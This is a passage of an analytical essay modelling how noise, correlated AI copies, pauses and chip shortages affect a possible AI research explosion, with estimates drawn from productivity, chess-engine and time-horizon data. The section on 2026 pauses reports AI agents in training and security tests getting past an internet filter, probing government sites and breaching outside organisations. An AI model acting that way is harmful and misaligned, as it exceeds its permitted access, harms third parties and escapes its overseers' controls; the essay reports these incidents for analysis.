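Using models from several companies may not be enough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, any number of such models is worth at most 1.3 independent forecasters. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because those figures come from separate research. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. If that pattern continues, AI systems that do research will make more similar mistakes as they improve.

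In these experiments, every copy attempted the same questions, each of which had a single right answer. Researchers, by contrast, can divide a problem among themselves, and one success is often enough. Studies of AI agents doing research have found more mixed results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), more than twenty agent runs tackled continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Every run combined the same two techniques under different names. The agents rarely looked for many ideas, although the prompt had strongly encouraged them to.

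*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found a smaller difference across many research areas. AI-generated ideas covered 7.5 per cent less ground than the same number of human papers. Ideas from different models overlapped almost as much as ideas in general, so a second model added little breadth.

Some of the sameness is easy to reduce. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Each copy received a slightly different and deliberately vague prompt. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that, without different starting directions, all the copies soon settled on the same ideas. The copies also shared findings and code, which can spread a mistaken assumption as quickly as a lucky discovery. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based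 Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that agents' reasoning overlapped more as their number grew and less as their models and instructions became more varied, which supports using varied teams.

There is also evidence that copies can have very different luck. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs of one model worked on the same research task from the same starting point. Each run soon settled on an approach and kept refining it. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and much more computing power did not close the gaps. This is only one task, but it suggests that copies' research results are less correlated than their answers to quiz questions, which have a correlation of 0.7.

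The odds of a breakthrough depend heavily on whether copies of an AI succeed or fail independently. If each of ten copies has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent if they are independent and 20 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, and a company can make them more independent by varying their models and instructions.

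Similar copies also slow average progress, which may matter more than the extra noise. In Kortum's search model, a researcher who draws an idea that a colleague has already drawn adds nothing, so more duplication means a lower λ. In the loop with β = 0.8, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.7 lowers ψ from 0.2 to −0.1, so growth that would have run away fades instead (own calculation).

### Uneven research effort

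Research input rises and falls with budgets, hiring and chip deliveries. If λ is below 1, these swings slow progress even when average input stays the same, because the extra input in good times adds less progress than the shortfall in bad times removes. If λ is 0.5 and input is 50 per cent above average half the time and 50 per cent below it the other half, progress runs at 1.225 times its normal speed in the good periods and 0.707 times in the bad ones. The average is 0.966, a loss of 3.4 per cent.

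For moderate swings, the fraction lost is about ½λ(1 − λ)v², where v is the standard deviation of input as a fraction of its mean. There is no loss at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, a company that stops all research half the time and doubles it the other half loses 29 per cent.

The feedback loop does not magnify this loss. If computing power C varies, the growth rate is θC^λA^ψ, and the explosion occurs when the total of C^λ accumulated over time reaches a fixed amount. The 3.4 per cent loss therefore delays an explosion due in five years by about two months (own calculation).

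Research effort can rise and fall without an outside shock. In Aghion and Howitt's model, the prospect of more research in the next period discourages research now, because a new innovation would soon lose its market. Under some conditions, research then alternates between high and low levels.

Barlevy (2004), in *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth*, argues that uneven investment does considerable harm to whole economies. In 1987 the economist Robert Lucas calculated that consumers would give up less than 0.1% of their consumption to eliminate business cycles. Lucas treated growth as fixed, so cycles affected his consumers only through fluctuations around the trend. In Barlevy's model, growth depends on investment with diminishing returns, so moving investment from booms to slumps raises growth without increasing total investment.

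The working-paper version, Barlevy (2003), estimates that removing fluctuations while holding average investment fixed would raise annual growth in American consumption per head from 2.0 to about 2.4 or 2.5 per cent. On that basis, cycles cost the equivalent of 8 to 10 per cent of consumption, about a hundred times Lucas's figure.

Depreciation explains much of why that gain looks so much larger than the 3.4 per cent in the research example. If capital wears out at 10 per cent a year, an economy growing at 2 per cent must add 12 per cent to its capital each year. An extra 0.4 or 0.5 points is only 3 to 4 per cent of that addition (own calculation). Software does not wear out in this way, so the smaller figure is the better guide for AI research with a similar λ.

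Barlevy also warns that smoothing fluctuations isn't always justified, even when they are very harmful. A town would gain nothing by spreading its spending on snow removal evenly over the year. Similarly, a laboratory may be right to concentrate its effort on the months after a discovery, when each experiment is worth more.

The best-known evidence on volatility and growth is Ramey and Ramey's *Cross-Country Evidence on the Link Between Volatility and Growth* (1995). Across 92 countries between 1962 and 1985, those whose growth varied more from year to year grew more slowly. Volatility alone explained only about 6 per cent of the differences in growth. After controls for investment, population growth, schooling and initial income, annual growth was more than half a percentage point lower in a country whose volatility was one standard deviation higher.

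Among 24 rich countries, the simple link between volatility and growth was slightly positive and not statistically significant. It became negative only after Ramey and Ramey added controls, mainly for initial income. The link hardly changed when they accounted for investment's share of output. This fits Barlevy's argument, in which volatility wastes investment, better than theories in which volatility discourages it.

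Later work weakens the case. *Are Average Growth Rate and Volatility Related?* reproduced the result but found that it depended on the countries in the sample and on the definition of growth. Ramey and Ramey measured growth by changes in logarithms, which creates a strong bias towards a negative link between volatility and growth. The half-variance gap between mean and median growth is a likely source of this bias. At the average variance in the sample of 92 countries, this gap alone would produce a little over a quarter of the estimated effect (own calculation). Kormendi and Meguire, and Grier and Tullock, had earlier found that more volatile countries grew faster.

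Even a firm correlation between volatility and slow growth across countries would not show that volatility is the cause, and it would be weak evidence about AI laboratories. One mechanism could apply to them, however. *Volatility and Growth* models firms that divide their money between short-term investment and slower projects that raise productivity. In bad times, firms with easy credit do more of the slow projects because they have less to gain from current production. Firms with tight credit cut those projects instead, which makes the economy more volatile and lowers average growth. An AI company that depends on new funding every year would be like a firm with tight credit.

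### How long a shock lasts

Brief fluctuations in research productivity mostly cancel out, but persistent ones build up. Suppose these fluctuations make A's growth rate vary around an average of 1 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If good and bad spells fade over about a month, the standard deviation of ln A after five years is 0.18, and the 95 per cent range for A extends a factor of 1.4 either side of the median. If they fade over about two years, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the factor is 4 (own calculation), even though the two kinds of fluctuation look equally large in any single month.

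A shock can also destroy capability that already exists. Suppose that a laboratory loses a small fraction ε of A, for instance because regulators ban a technique. The explosion is then delayed by roughly the time the loop needs to regain the lost ground:

delay ≈ ε/g₀

A 10 per cent loss of A when A is growing at 0.2 a year delays the explosion by about half a year. The feedback exponent ψ has little effect on the delay, which is 0.53 years at ψ = 0.2 and 0.56 years at ψ = 1. The same loss causes a shorter delay if it comes later, when A is growing faster. Once growth has reached 2 a year, a 10 per cent loss delays the explosion by less than three weeks (own calculation).

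A pause takes away time instead of capability. If all research stops for two weeks and then resumes where it left off, the explosion comes two weeks later, whenever the pause happens. When growth is faster, a pause leaves A further below where it would have been, but the loop also makes up the missed growth faster, so the delay is the same.

If pauses are the only shocks, the loop still explodes once its working time reaches the required total. The earlier result that noise proportional to the drift rules out infinity under the Itô convention does not apply to pauses, although they seemed to be an example of such noise. Brownian noise can make research productivity negative for a time, whereas a pause can only reduce it to zero. With two-week pauses that begin at random about twice per year of work, an explosion due after five years of work is delayed by 20 weeks on average, with a standard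 deviation of about six weeks (own calculation).

### Shortages and pauses

A shortage of chips or electricity slows the growth of research input while it lasts and affects many companies at once. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three manufacturers, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Electricity is a similar constraint. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

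A chip shortage can affect the loop much more than a short pause does. The loop with r = 1.25 explodes after five years on a fixed stock of chips, but after 1.8 years if the stock grows at a rate of 1 a year. A shortage that halves this growth rate for two years delays the explosion to about 2.5 years, and one that stops the growth for two years delays it to 3.4 (own calculation, with λ = 1). The delay occurs even if companies lose no chips, because their research input falls further behind its earlier path with each month of shortage.

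In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted parts of their own training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

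In late September, OpenAI began a broader pause covering all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) links it instead to incidents during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The hold on its largest run had ended in August, but the September pause was apparently still in effect in early October.

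None of these pauses stopped all research at either company. If a pause halves a company's research input for two weeks and λ is 0.5, the company loses about four days of progress. It can recover some of the lost progress by working harder afterwards. After a complete two-week stop, doubling research input for two weeks reduces the loss from 14 days to about eight (own calculations). The field as a whole loses less, since other companies carry on.

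The September pause could be more serious if it lasts, because it covers much of the work on OpenAI's strongest models. Several companies may also pause work at the same time. The August measures at OpenAI and Anthropic both followed break-ins by the companies' own AI agents during security tests. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports similar breaches by Anthropic's models.

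AI progress itself helped cause these pauses, since weaker models could not have broken into other companies' systems. Rapid progress can also cause shortages, because it attracts investment and raises demand for chips and power. A modeller who assumes that pauses arrive at a fixed rate per year would miss this connection.

Whether progress itself causes interruptions can determine whether growth runs away. If every doubling of A caused an incident that stopped all research for two weeks, no doubling could take less than two weeks. This would rule out an explosion, just as Ord's minimum generation time does. But A could still double up to 26 times a year (a growth rate of 18 a year), which is fast enough to pass almost any dangerous level soon. If each doubling led to a six-month pause, A could at most quadruple each year (own calculation).

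## How noisy research productivity has been

The chance that a loop fails or takes off by luck depends heavily on the volatility σ, and the values used so far were assumptions. Measuring σ for AI software would require a yearly record of research effort and the progress it produced. AI's record is short and poor, so much of the evidence comes from older fields, including chess programs, national economies and the costs of industrial products.

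### Four ways to add noise to the Jones equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, add noise to the Jones equation in order to fit it to data. This is the work behind Epoch AI's estimates of r for software. They begin with the solution of the equation without noise. Between two dates,

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × (total of I^λ between the two dates)

Measured by A^β, a given amount of research adds the same amount of progress however advanced the field is. Erdil and colleagues add noise by replacing the constant productivity θ with a Lévy process, a type of random process that includes Brownian motion but also allows sudden jumps.

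In their first noise structure, each unit of research gets its own draw of luck. In the second, all research under way at a given moment shares one draw, so a bad month affects everyone. If research input quadruples and λ = 1, expected progress on the scale of A^β quadruples in both cases. With Brownian noise, separate draws partly cancel, so the noise doubles, while with a shared draw it quadruples.

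This affects the estimates because a statistical fit gives less weight to years with more expected noise. If the two structures start with the same noise, a disappointing year after the expansion could be two standard deviations below expectation with separate draws but only one with a shared draw. The two structures then give different estimates of λ, β and r from the same data. Erdil and colleagues say the differences are substantial in practice.

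In the third structure, as ideas get harder to find, discoveries arrive less often per unit of research but each still adds the same percentage to A, as in Kortum's search model. With separate draws on the scale of A^β, discoveries keep arriving at the same rate per unit of research, but each adds a smaller percentage to A. The fourth structure, called Feller diffusion, is close to the third but has no jumps. Its advantage is an exact formula for the probability of each outcome, which Roodman worked out for his model of the world economy.

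If AI does all the research, the choice of structure also determines whether runaway growth is possible. The table applies the earlier rule for the noise exponent.

| Noise structure | Where the noise exponent falls | Outcome when r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draw for each unit of research | below the dividing line | runaway growth is possible |
| One shared draw | above the dividing line | A never reaches infinity |
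| Fixed percentage steps that arrive less often | on the dividing line | depends on the size of the noise |
| Feller diffusion | on the dividing line | depends on the size of the noise |

*Own calculation from Feller's test, for Brownian noise under the Itô convention and a fixed stock of chips.*

Erdil and colleagues think the structure should be chosen using data, since theory does not settle the choice. If research effort expands fast enough to keep growth steady, yearly noise in ln A fades as the field advances under the first structure but stays constant under the other three (own calculation). This difference should be visible in a long record.

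### Productivity in the United States

The longest record they fit is US total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The data come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues and cover every year from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, so simply dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 0.27.

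The noisy version of the equation, with the third structure and no jumps, gives β = 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82). Their ratio, r = λ/β, is about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06 if λ is above zero. The data therefore constrain the ratio much more tightly than either exponent.

The exponents are hard to separate because productivity and research input rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. When two explanatory series have a correlation of ρ, n observations distinguish their effects about as well as n(1 − ρ²) observations would if the series were uncorrelated. Here, 67 observations are equivalent to about 3.

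The fit also gives little evidence that research input affects productivity. A test of λ = 0 gives p = 0.13, so a record like this one would not be very surprising even if the measured input had no effect. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 bootstrap samples, which imitate the original data, λ was negative in six. The problem may be the input measure, which divides spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with four or more years of college. Erdil and colleagues doubt that this captures the research that raises productivity.

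Noise may also hide a real effect. Productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, and few people would attribute that to researchers losing knowledge. Measured productivity also depends on how statisticians estimate capital, skills and output, so some of its variation is unrelated to luck in research.

### A chess engine and other software

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a much better record. Volunteers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests a day as research input and infer efficiency from playing strength. On their scale, gaining 100 points in Elo, the standard chess rating, is equivalent to doubling computing power (own calculation from their formula).

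The 255 observations give β = 0.476 (standard error 0.066), λ = 0.392 (0.079) and r = 0.825 (0.15). Input and progress moved less closely together here, and the test of λ = 0 gives p = 0.004. The fitted model also predicted the last fifth of the record better than a model in which input has no effect, and its likelihood was about 16 times as high (own calculation).

These figures imply a feedback exponent ψ of about −0.08, so growth would fade slowly if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. But r is only 1.2 standard errors below 1, so the data do not rule out runaway growth (own calculations). The estimate also depends on why input changed. Volunteers may run more tests because the program is already improving quickly, and the estimate would wrongly count this as an effect of testing.

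Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests r = 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut assumes that growth has settled at the rate that research input can sustain. With these exponents, a small gap between actual growth and that rate takes almost eight years to halve (own calculation), but the record covers only about eleven years.

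In 2020 Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions, and its efficiency jumped. To allow for this, Erdil and colleagues fitted noise with occasional large upward jumps. When the data excluded the 2020 jump, the fitted noise was close to Brownian. Jumps that large are rather uncommon even in simulations of the model with jumps.

One event can therefore change how noisy an entire field appears. The heavy-tailed noise that allows for such jumps has infinite variance. If it described research exactly, the measured σ would keep rising as the record got longer, and no single value would be correct.

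For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress over the whole period. They counted the authors who published in each field and started from a wide prior that gave r a 90 per cent probability of being between 0.03 and 37.5.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
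| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs for formal logic | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

*Estimates from Erdil and colleagues.*

A single total for each field narrows the estimate of r considerably, but it contains no information about good and bad years. The intervals are wide because there is little data. Even the totals can be rough. For example, the two-year doubling time for logic programs combines Moore's law with a statement that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

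The separate exponents are even less certain. For computer vision, λ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 6.0 and β from 0.2 to 4.1. This uncertainty affects the estimated date of an explosion, which depends on ψ. With r = 1.4 and growth starting at 1 a year, the explosion comes after five years if λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, but after two and a half years if both exponents are twice as large (own calculation).

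### Fifty-three technologies as random walks

Farmer and Lafond tested their random walk on cost data that include a yearly record and a volatility for each technology. They collected 66 series and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. Most come from the chemical industry. Only five improved faster than 0.12 a year, and these are the closest to AI software.

| Technology | Years of data | Improvement rate | Volatility | Volatility divided by rate |
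|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

*Rates and volatilities from Farmer and Lafond, in log units per year; the last column is an own calculation.*

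Technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. A straight line fitted to all 53 technologies gives a volatility of 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate, and accounts for 87 per cent of the differences in volatility. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

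The relationship between volatility and the growth rate also gives evidence about the form of the noise. Volatility should rise with the square root of the growth rate if progress consists of independent discoveries, and in proportion to it if the productivity of all research fluctuates together. A second fit by Farmer and Lafond, on logarithmic scales, gives an exponent of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.06, which lies between the 0.5 expected in the first case and the 1 expected in the second.

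If volatility rose in this way within a single accelerating field, the noise exponent would be 1 + 0.72ψ. That is above the dividing line of 1 + ψ/2, so under the Itô convention growth could never reach infinity (own calculation). But a pattern across fields is weak evidence about any one field, because DNA sequencing and milk differ in much more than their rates of improvement.

Good years also tend to follow good years. Assuming that 0.63 of each year's shock carries over into the next fits the forecast errors best, but a weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies is only 0.25. These figures imply correlations of 0.45 and 0.24 between consecutive years' changes (own calculation).

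Some of this correlation may be an artefact of averaging. Many of the series record the average cost over a year, which spreads the effect of an autumn shock across two years. Averaging alone would create an apparent carry-over of 0.27 in a pure random walk (own calculation). Farmer and Lafond's mean estimate across technologies is also 0.27 once they leave out eight likely outliers.

Farmer and Lafond's test of 6,391 forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead, supports the higher figure. With no carry-over, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. A carry-over of 0.25 also failed a test of the whole distribution of errors, but 0.63 passed.

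Over several years, a yearly volatility of 0.3 behaves like 0.36 if the carry-over is 0.25, and like 0.41 if it is 0.63 (own calculation).

Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails, unlike in the case of Stockfish. Their forecasts also improved as they increased the past data used from 4 years to 16, which suggests that trends in these technologies are fairly stable. They found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

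Costs, however, are an imperfect guide to research because they also move with wages, raw material prices and profit margins. This probably makes them noisier than the underlying technology. But selecting technologies with significant cost trends tends to make the sample less noisy, because a noisy series is less likely to show such a trend. One excluded series, the cost of nuclear electricity, rose by 0.13 a year with a volatility of 0.22.

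### Algorithmic progress in AI

For AI, researchers usually estimate how much less computing power is needed each year to train a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

They place 179 models on a common scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs, they estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. This estimate comes from three families of Llama models, each of which used a single training recipe. Capability rose by 0.297 units a year with training compute held fixed, and by 0.168 units for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.77, so the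 central estimate is that a year of better algorithms raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of how much compute adds to capability, which is 0.20 based on the Llama 2 models and 0.12 based on the Llama 3.1 models. For the same yearly gain in capability, 0.20 implies a 4.4-fold improvement a year and 0.12 implies a 12-fold one (own calculation). Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but found no strong reason to leave it out.

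The range of 1 to 50 therefore describes uncertainty about the average rate of efficiency growth, not how much growth varied from year to year. Treating it as a 95 per cent range of yearly outcomes would give σ = 1.0 (own calculation), even though a perfectly smooth trend could have produced the same interval.

Results also differ between studies largely because the studies measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of threefold yearly gains for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), and of 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly gains for the whole process of building a model. If research input triples each year, as they assume, these estimates imply r = 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 (own calculation). All three values rely on the shortcut that went wrong for Stockfish.

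Research input, the denominator, is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues would measure it as a spending-weighted average of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, but they found no data on the last of these. Better records from AI companies could considerably narrow the range of estimates for r without making progress any less random.

### How much comes from a few innovations

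*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence of uneven progress. An earlier estimate put the total gain in language models' training efficiency at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that total by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring the loss.

Most of the innovations had little effect. Several well-known changes each improved efficiency less than twofold. Together with the move to a new architecture, they made small models 7.9 times as efficient, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7. The improvements overlapped, so each added less once the others were in place.

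The architecture mattered far more in large models. Before 2017, language models commonly used the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. The Transformer, which can process a whole passage in parallel, then replaced it. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extrapolating from these results gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the computing scale of 2017 and, for an early training recipe, 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

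A second change, training models on more data for their size (Chinchilla scaling), added another factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer contributes 72 per cent of that gain, and the two changes together contribute 88 per cent. They conclude that progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

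The percentages depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while the 2023 figure applies to vastly larger training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling by a quarter, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. Their total falls short of the earlier one by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations could explain the difference, which would make progress less concentrated.

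The gains from a single discovery can also be spread over many years. Laboratories took time to adopt the Transformer, and its advantage kept growing as they bought more chips. Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries after 2017 may have been the delayed benefit of that one. In that case, a smooth record of progress is weak evidence about how evenly ideas arrive.

Even the growth rate depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a technique that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. These models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

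If past gains needed ever more computing power, a software loop on a fixed stock of chips would start more slowly than the historical record suggests. Its volatility would also be hard to infer from that record, because steady growth in computing power helped to smooth past progress.

### What value of σ the evidence supports

None of these studies measures σ for AI software. Even error-free data from 2012 to 2023 would give only eleven yearly changes, so the true σ could be 30 per cent below the estimate or 75 per cent above it. Measurement error would also inflate the estimate. If each year's estimate of ln A had an error of 0.3, the yearly changes would have a volatility of 0.42 even without any real noise (own calculations). Such errors would make successive changes negatively correlated, because overestimating A in one year makes the next year's gain look too small. In the cost data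 the correlations are positive, which suggests that the variation is mostly real.

What remains is to scale up from other evidence. The table does this for a growth rate of 1.1 a year, or threefold.

| Basis for the estimate | σ |
|---|---|
| Independent improvements of 10% each | 0.32 |
| Independent improvements of 50% each | 0.67 |
| Cost data, logarithmic fit | 0.54 |
| Cost data, straight-line fit | 0.86 |
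| Cost data, straight-line fit with a carry-over of 0.63 | 1.2 |
| One 77-fold change of architecture every eleven years, on its own | 1.3 |

*Own calculations from the formula for discoveries of equal size and from the fits by Farmer and Lafond.*

The first two rows depend on the size of a typical improvement. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most improvements are smaller than 50 per cent, which favours a σ below 0.67 in years without a major change of method. The cost data reach higher values only by extrapolation, since even DNA sequencing improved more slowly than 1.1 a year. The last row is based on a single event.

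A σ of about 0.3 to 0.9 seems reasonable for ordinary progress, with higher values if new architectures count as noise. In the earlier example with proportional noise, ψ = 1 and growth of 1.1 a year, the chance of failure reached about 10 per cent only when σ was near 1. If the 1.1 is instead growth along the typical path, which is closer to what these studies measure, σ has to be about 1.3 (own calculation). Most of the evidence points to a σ below both figures, but not by enough to rule out values that high.

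That example also depends on the same losses of knowledge that made its failures hard to believe. With typical growth of 1.1 a year and σ = 1, software efficiency would fall in about one year in seven (own calculation). The large values in the table come mainly from price movements and rare breakthroughs, and a breakthrough can only raise A.

For AI software, a large σ mostly makes it uncertain when runaway growth starts. In the earlier model where every improvement raises A, a first step of 50 per cent corresponds to a σ of about 0.6 (own calculation). Growth in that model always explodes, and chance affects only the date, with a standard deviation of 44 per cent of the mean wait.

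## Telling acceleration from luck in AI data

A forecaster can run a random model thousands of times but can observe only one actual path of AI progress. If measured growth rises for a year or two, the feedback may have strengthened, or the laboratories may have been lucky. A steady growth rate is just as ambiguous, because bad luck can cancel a real acceleration.

How far luck can mislead depends on the length of the record. In a random walk, as in the earlier forecasts of capability, the growth rate estimated over n years is off by the average of n yearly shocks. So

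standard error of estimated growth = σ/√n

With σ = 0.3, one year of data gives a standard error of 0.3, and nine years reduce it to 0.1.

### Whether luck can imitate acceleration

Kendiukhov correctly found that high volatility can make runaway (hyperbolic) growth look exponential. Exponential growth can also look hyperbolic during what would be the early years of an explosion, although Kendiukhov claims it cannot.

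Without noise, the loop with ψ = 0.2 and a starting growth rate of 1 a year explodes after five years, and ln A rises by 1.12 in the first year and 1.44 in the second. With σ = 0.3, there is a 22 per cent chance that the second year looks slower than the first. Steady exponential growth with the same volatility also has a 22 per cent chance of appearing to speed up by at least 0.32, the increase in the explosive loop without noise (own calculations). Even three years of data prove little, because under steady growth the three yearly figures are equally likely to come in any order, so each is higher than the last one time in six.

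Kendiukhov's second claim is nearly true late in an explosion. In the fourth year, ln A rises by 3.47, which steady growth would almost never match, but by then only a year remains. The "barometer" he suggests, which tracks departures from exponential growth, would still be unreliable two years into this loop.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how much evidence an ideal barometer would need. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time and an observer records every date. The observer must then decide whether improvements keep arriving at the same average rate or whether each one raises the rate by a known factor. If ℓ is the logarithm of that factor, a 5 per cent risk of error in either direction requires about

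3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements when ℓ is small. The table applies their results to a loop with ψ = 0.39.

| Each improvement raises A by | Improvements needed | Share of expected time left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | 60% | 10 months |
| 10% | about 30 | 33% | 6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 9% | 1.7 months |

*Own calculation from the results of Li and colleagues, with A starting at a growth rate that would double it in 4.5 months.*

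An observer can tell acceleration from luck early if progress comes in small steps, because luck averages out over many of them. If each step doubles A, the observer becomes confident only when the explosion is almost over. Real observers would do worse, since they do not know the starting rate or see every improvement. Not knowing the starting rate might by itself raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 per cent. An observer who repeats the test after each improvement will also raise false alarms more often than the nominal 5 per cent.

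Some responses must start before there is proof that progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues find that, when each step doubles A, a response with a twelve-month lead time must start while the average wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. In the example above, the average wait is only 4.5 months at the outset, so even a response started then would have a lower chance than that.

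### The speed-up in METR's time horizons

Nobody has a dated list of every improvement in AI, so most of the evidence comes from tests. In a January table, METR (2026) estimates that its time horizon, measured at a 50 per cent success rate, has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 88.6 days since 2024. The natural logarithm of the horizon has therefore grown by 1.29 a year since 2019 and 2.86 a year since 2024.

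The later period lasts about 1.9 years, ending in November 2025. If growth had been 1.29 a year throughout, the later estimate would have a standard error of σ/√1.9, or 0.73σ. The gap of 1.57 is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so σ would have to be at least about 1.1 for luck alone to explain it. This threshold depends on the details of the comparison.

| Comparison | σ that luck would need |
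|---|---|
| Growth since 2024 against growth since 2019 | 1.1 |
| Same, allowing for the overlap between the two periods | 1.3 |
| Same, also allowing for a search for the best starting date | 0.9 |
| First comparison, with METR's older set of tasks | 0.7 |
| First comparison, but starting from the last model of 2023 | 0.7 |

*Own calculations, which treat METR's fitted trends as simple averages.*

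The overlap between the two periods strengthens the case for a real change, because periods that share many of the same shocks should differ less by chance. But the choice of dates weakens the case, because someone who looks for the most striking break in a record will usually find one. The gap therefore has to exceed about three standard errors instead of two. The last row starts from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes two years later, a growth rate of 2.19 a year instead of 2.86.

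The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time about as much as the choice of dates. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days. When METR moved to 228 tasks, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. About a third of the apparent acceleration depends on this change of tasks.

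A σ of 0.7 to 1.3 is high, but other evidence puts the volatility of software efficiency at roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and time horizons may be more volatile than efficiency. Luck could therefore explain part of the gap, and perhaps all of it under the less favourable comparisons.

### Errors that bend the trend

Errors that affect only the strongest models can look like acceleration. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Lowering only the last point in the series by 20 per cent would reduce growth since 2024 from 2.86 to about 2.74 a year (own calculation), so this mistake explains little of the apparent acceleration.

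Other choices have larger effects. METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours on the full set of tasks but just over 7 hours on the private ones. How long people take on the tasks is also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The longest times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very unsure of the size.

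The lower end of the scale has a different distortion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this range between late 2023 and early 2025, so the scale itself may have caused some of the speed-up.

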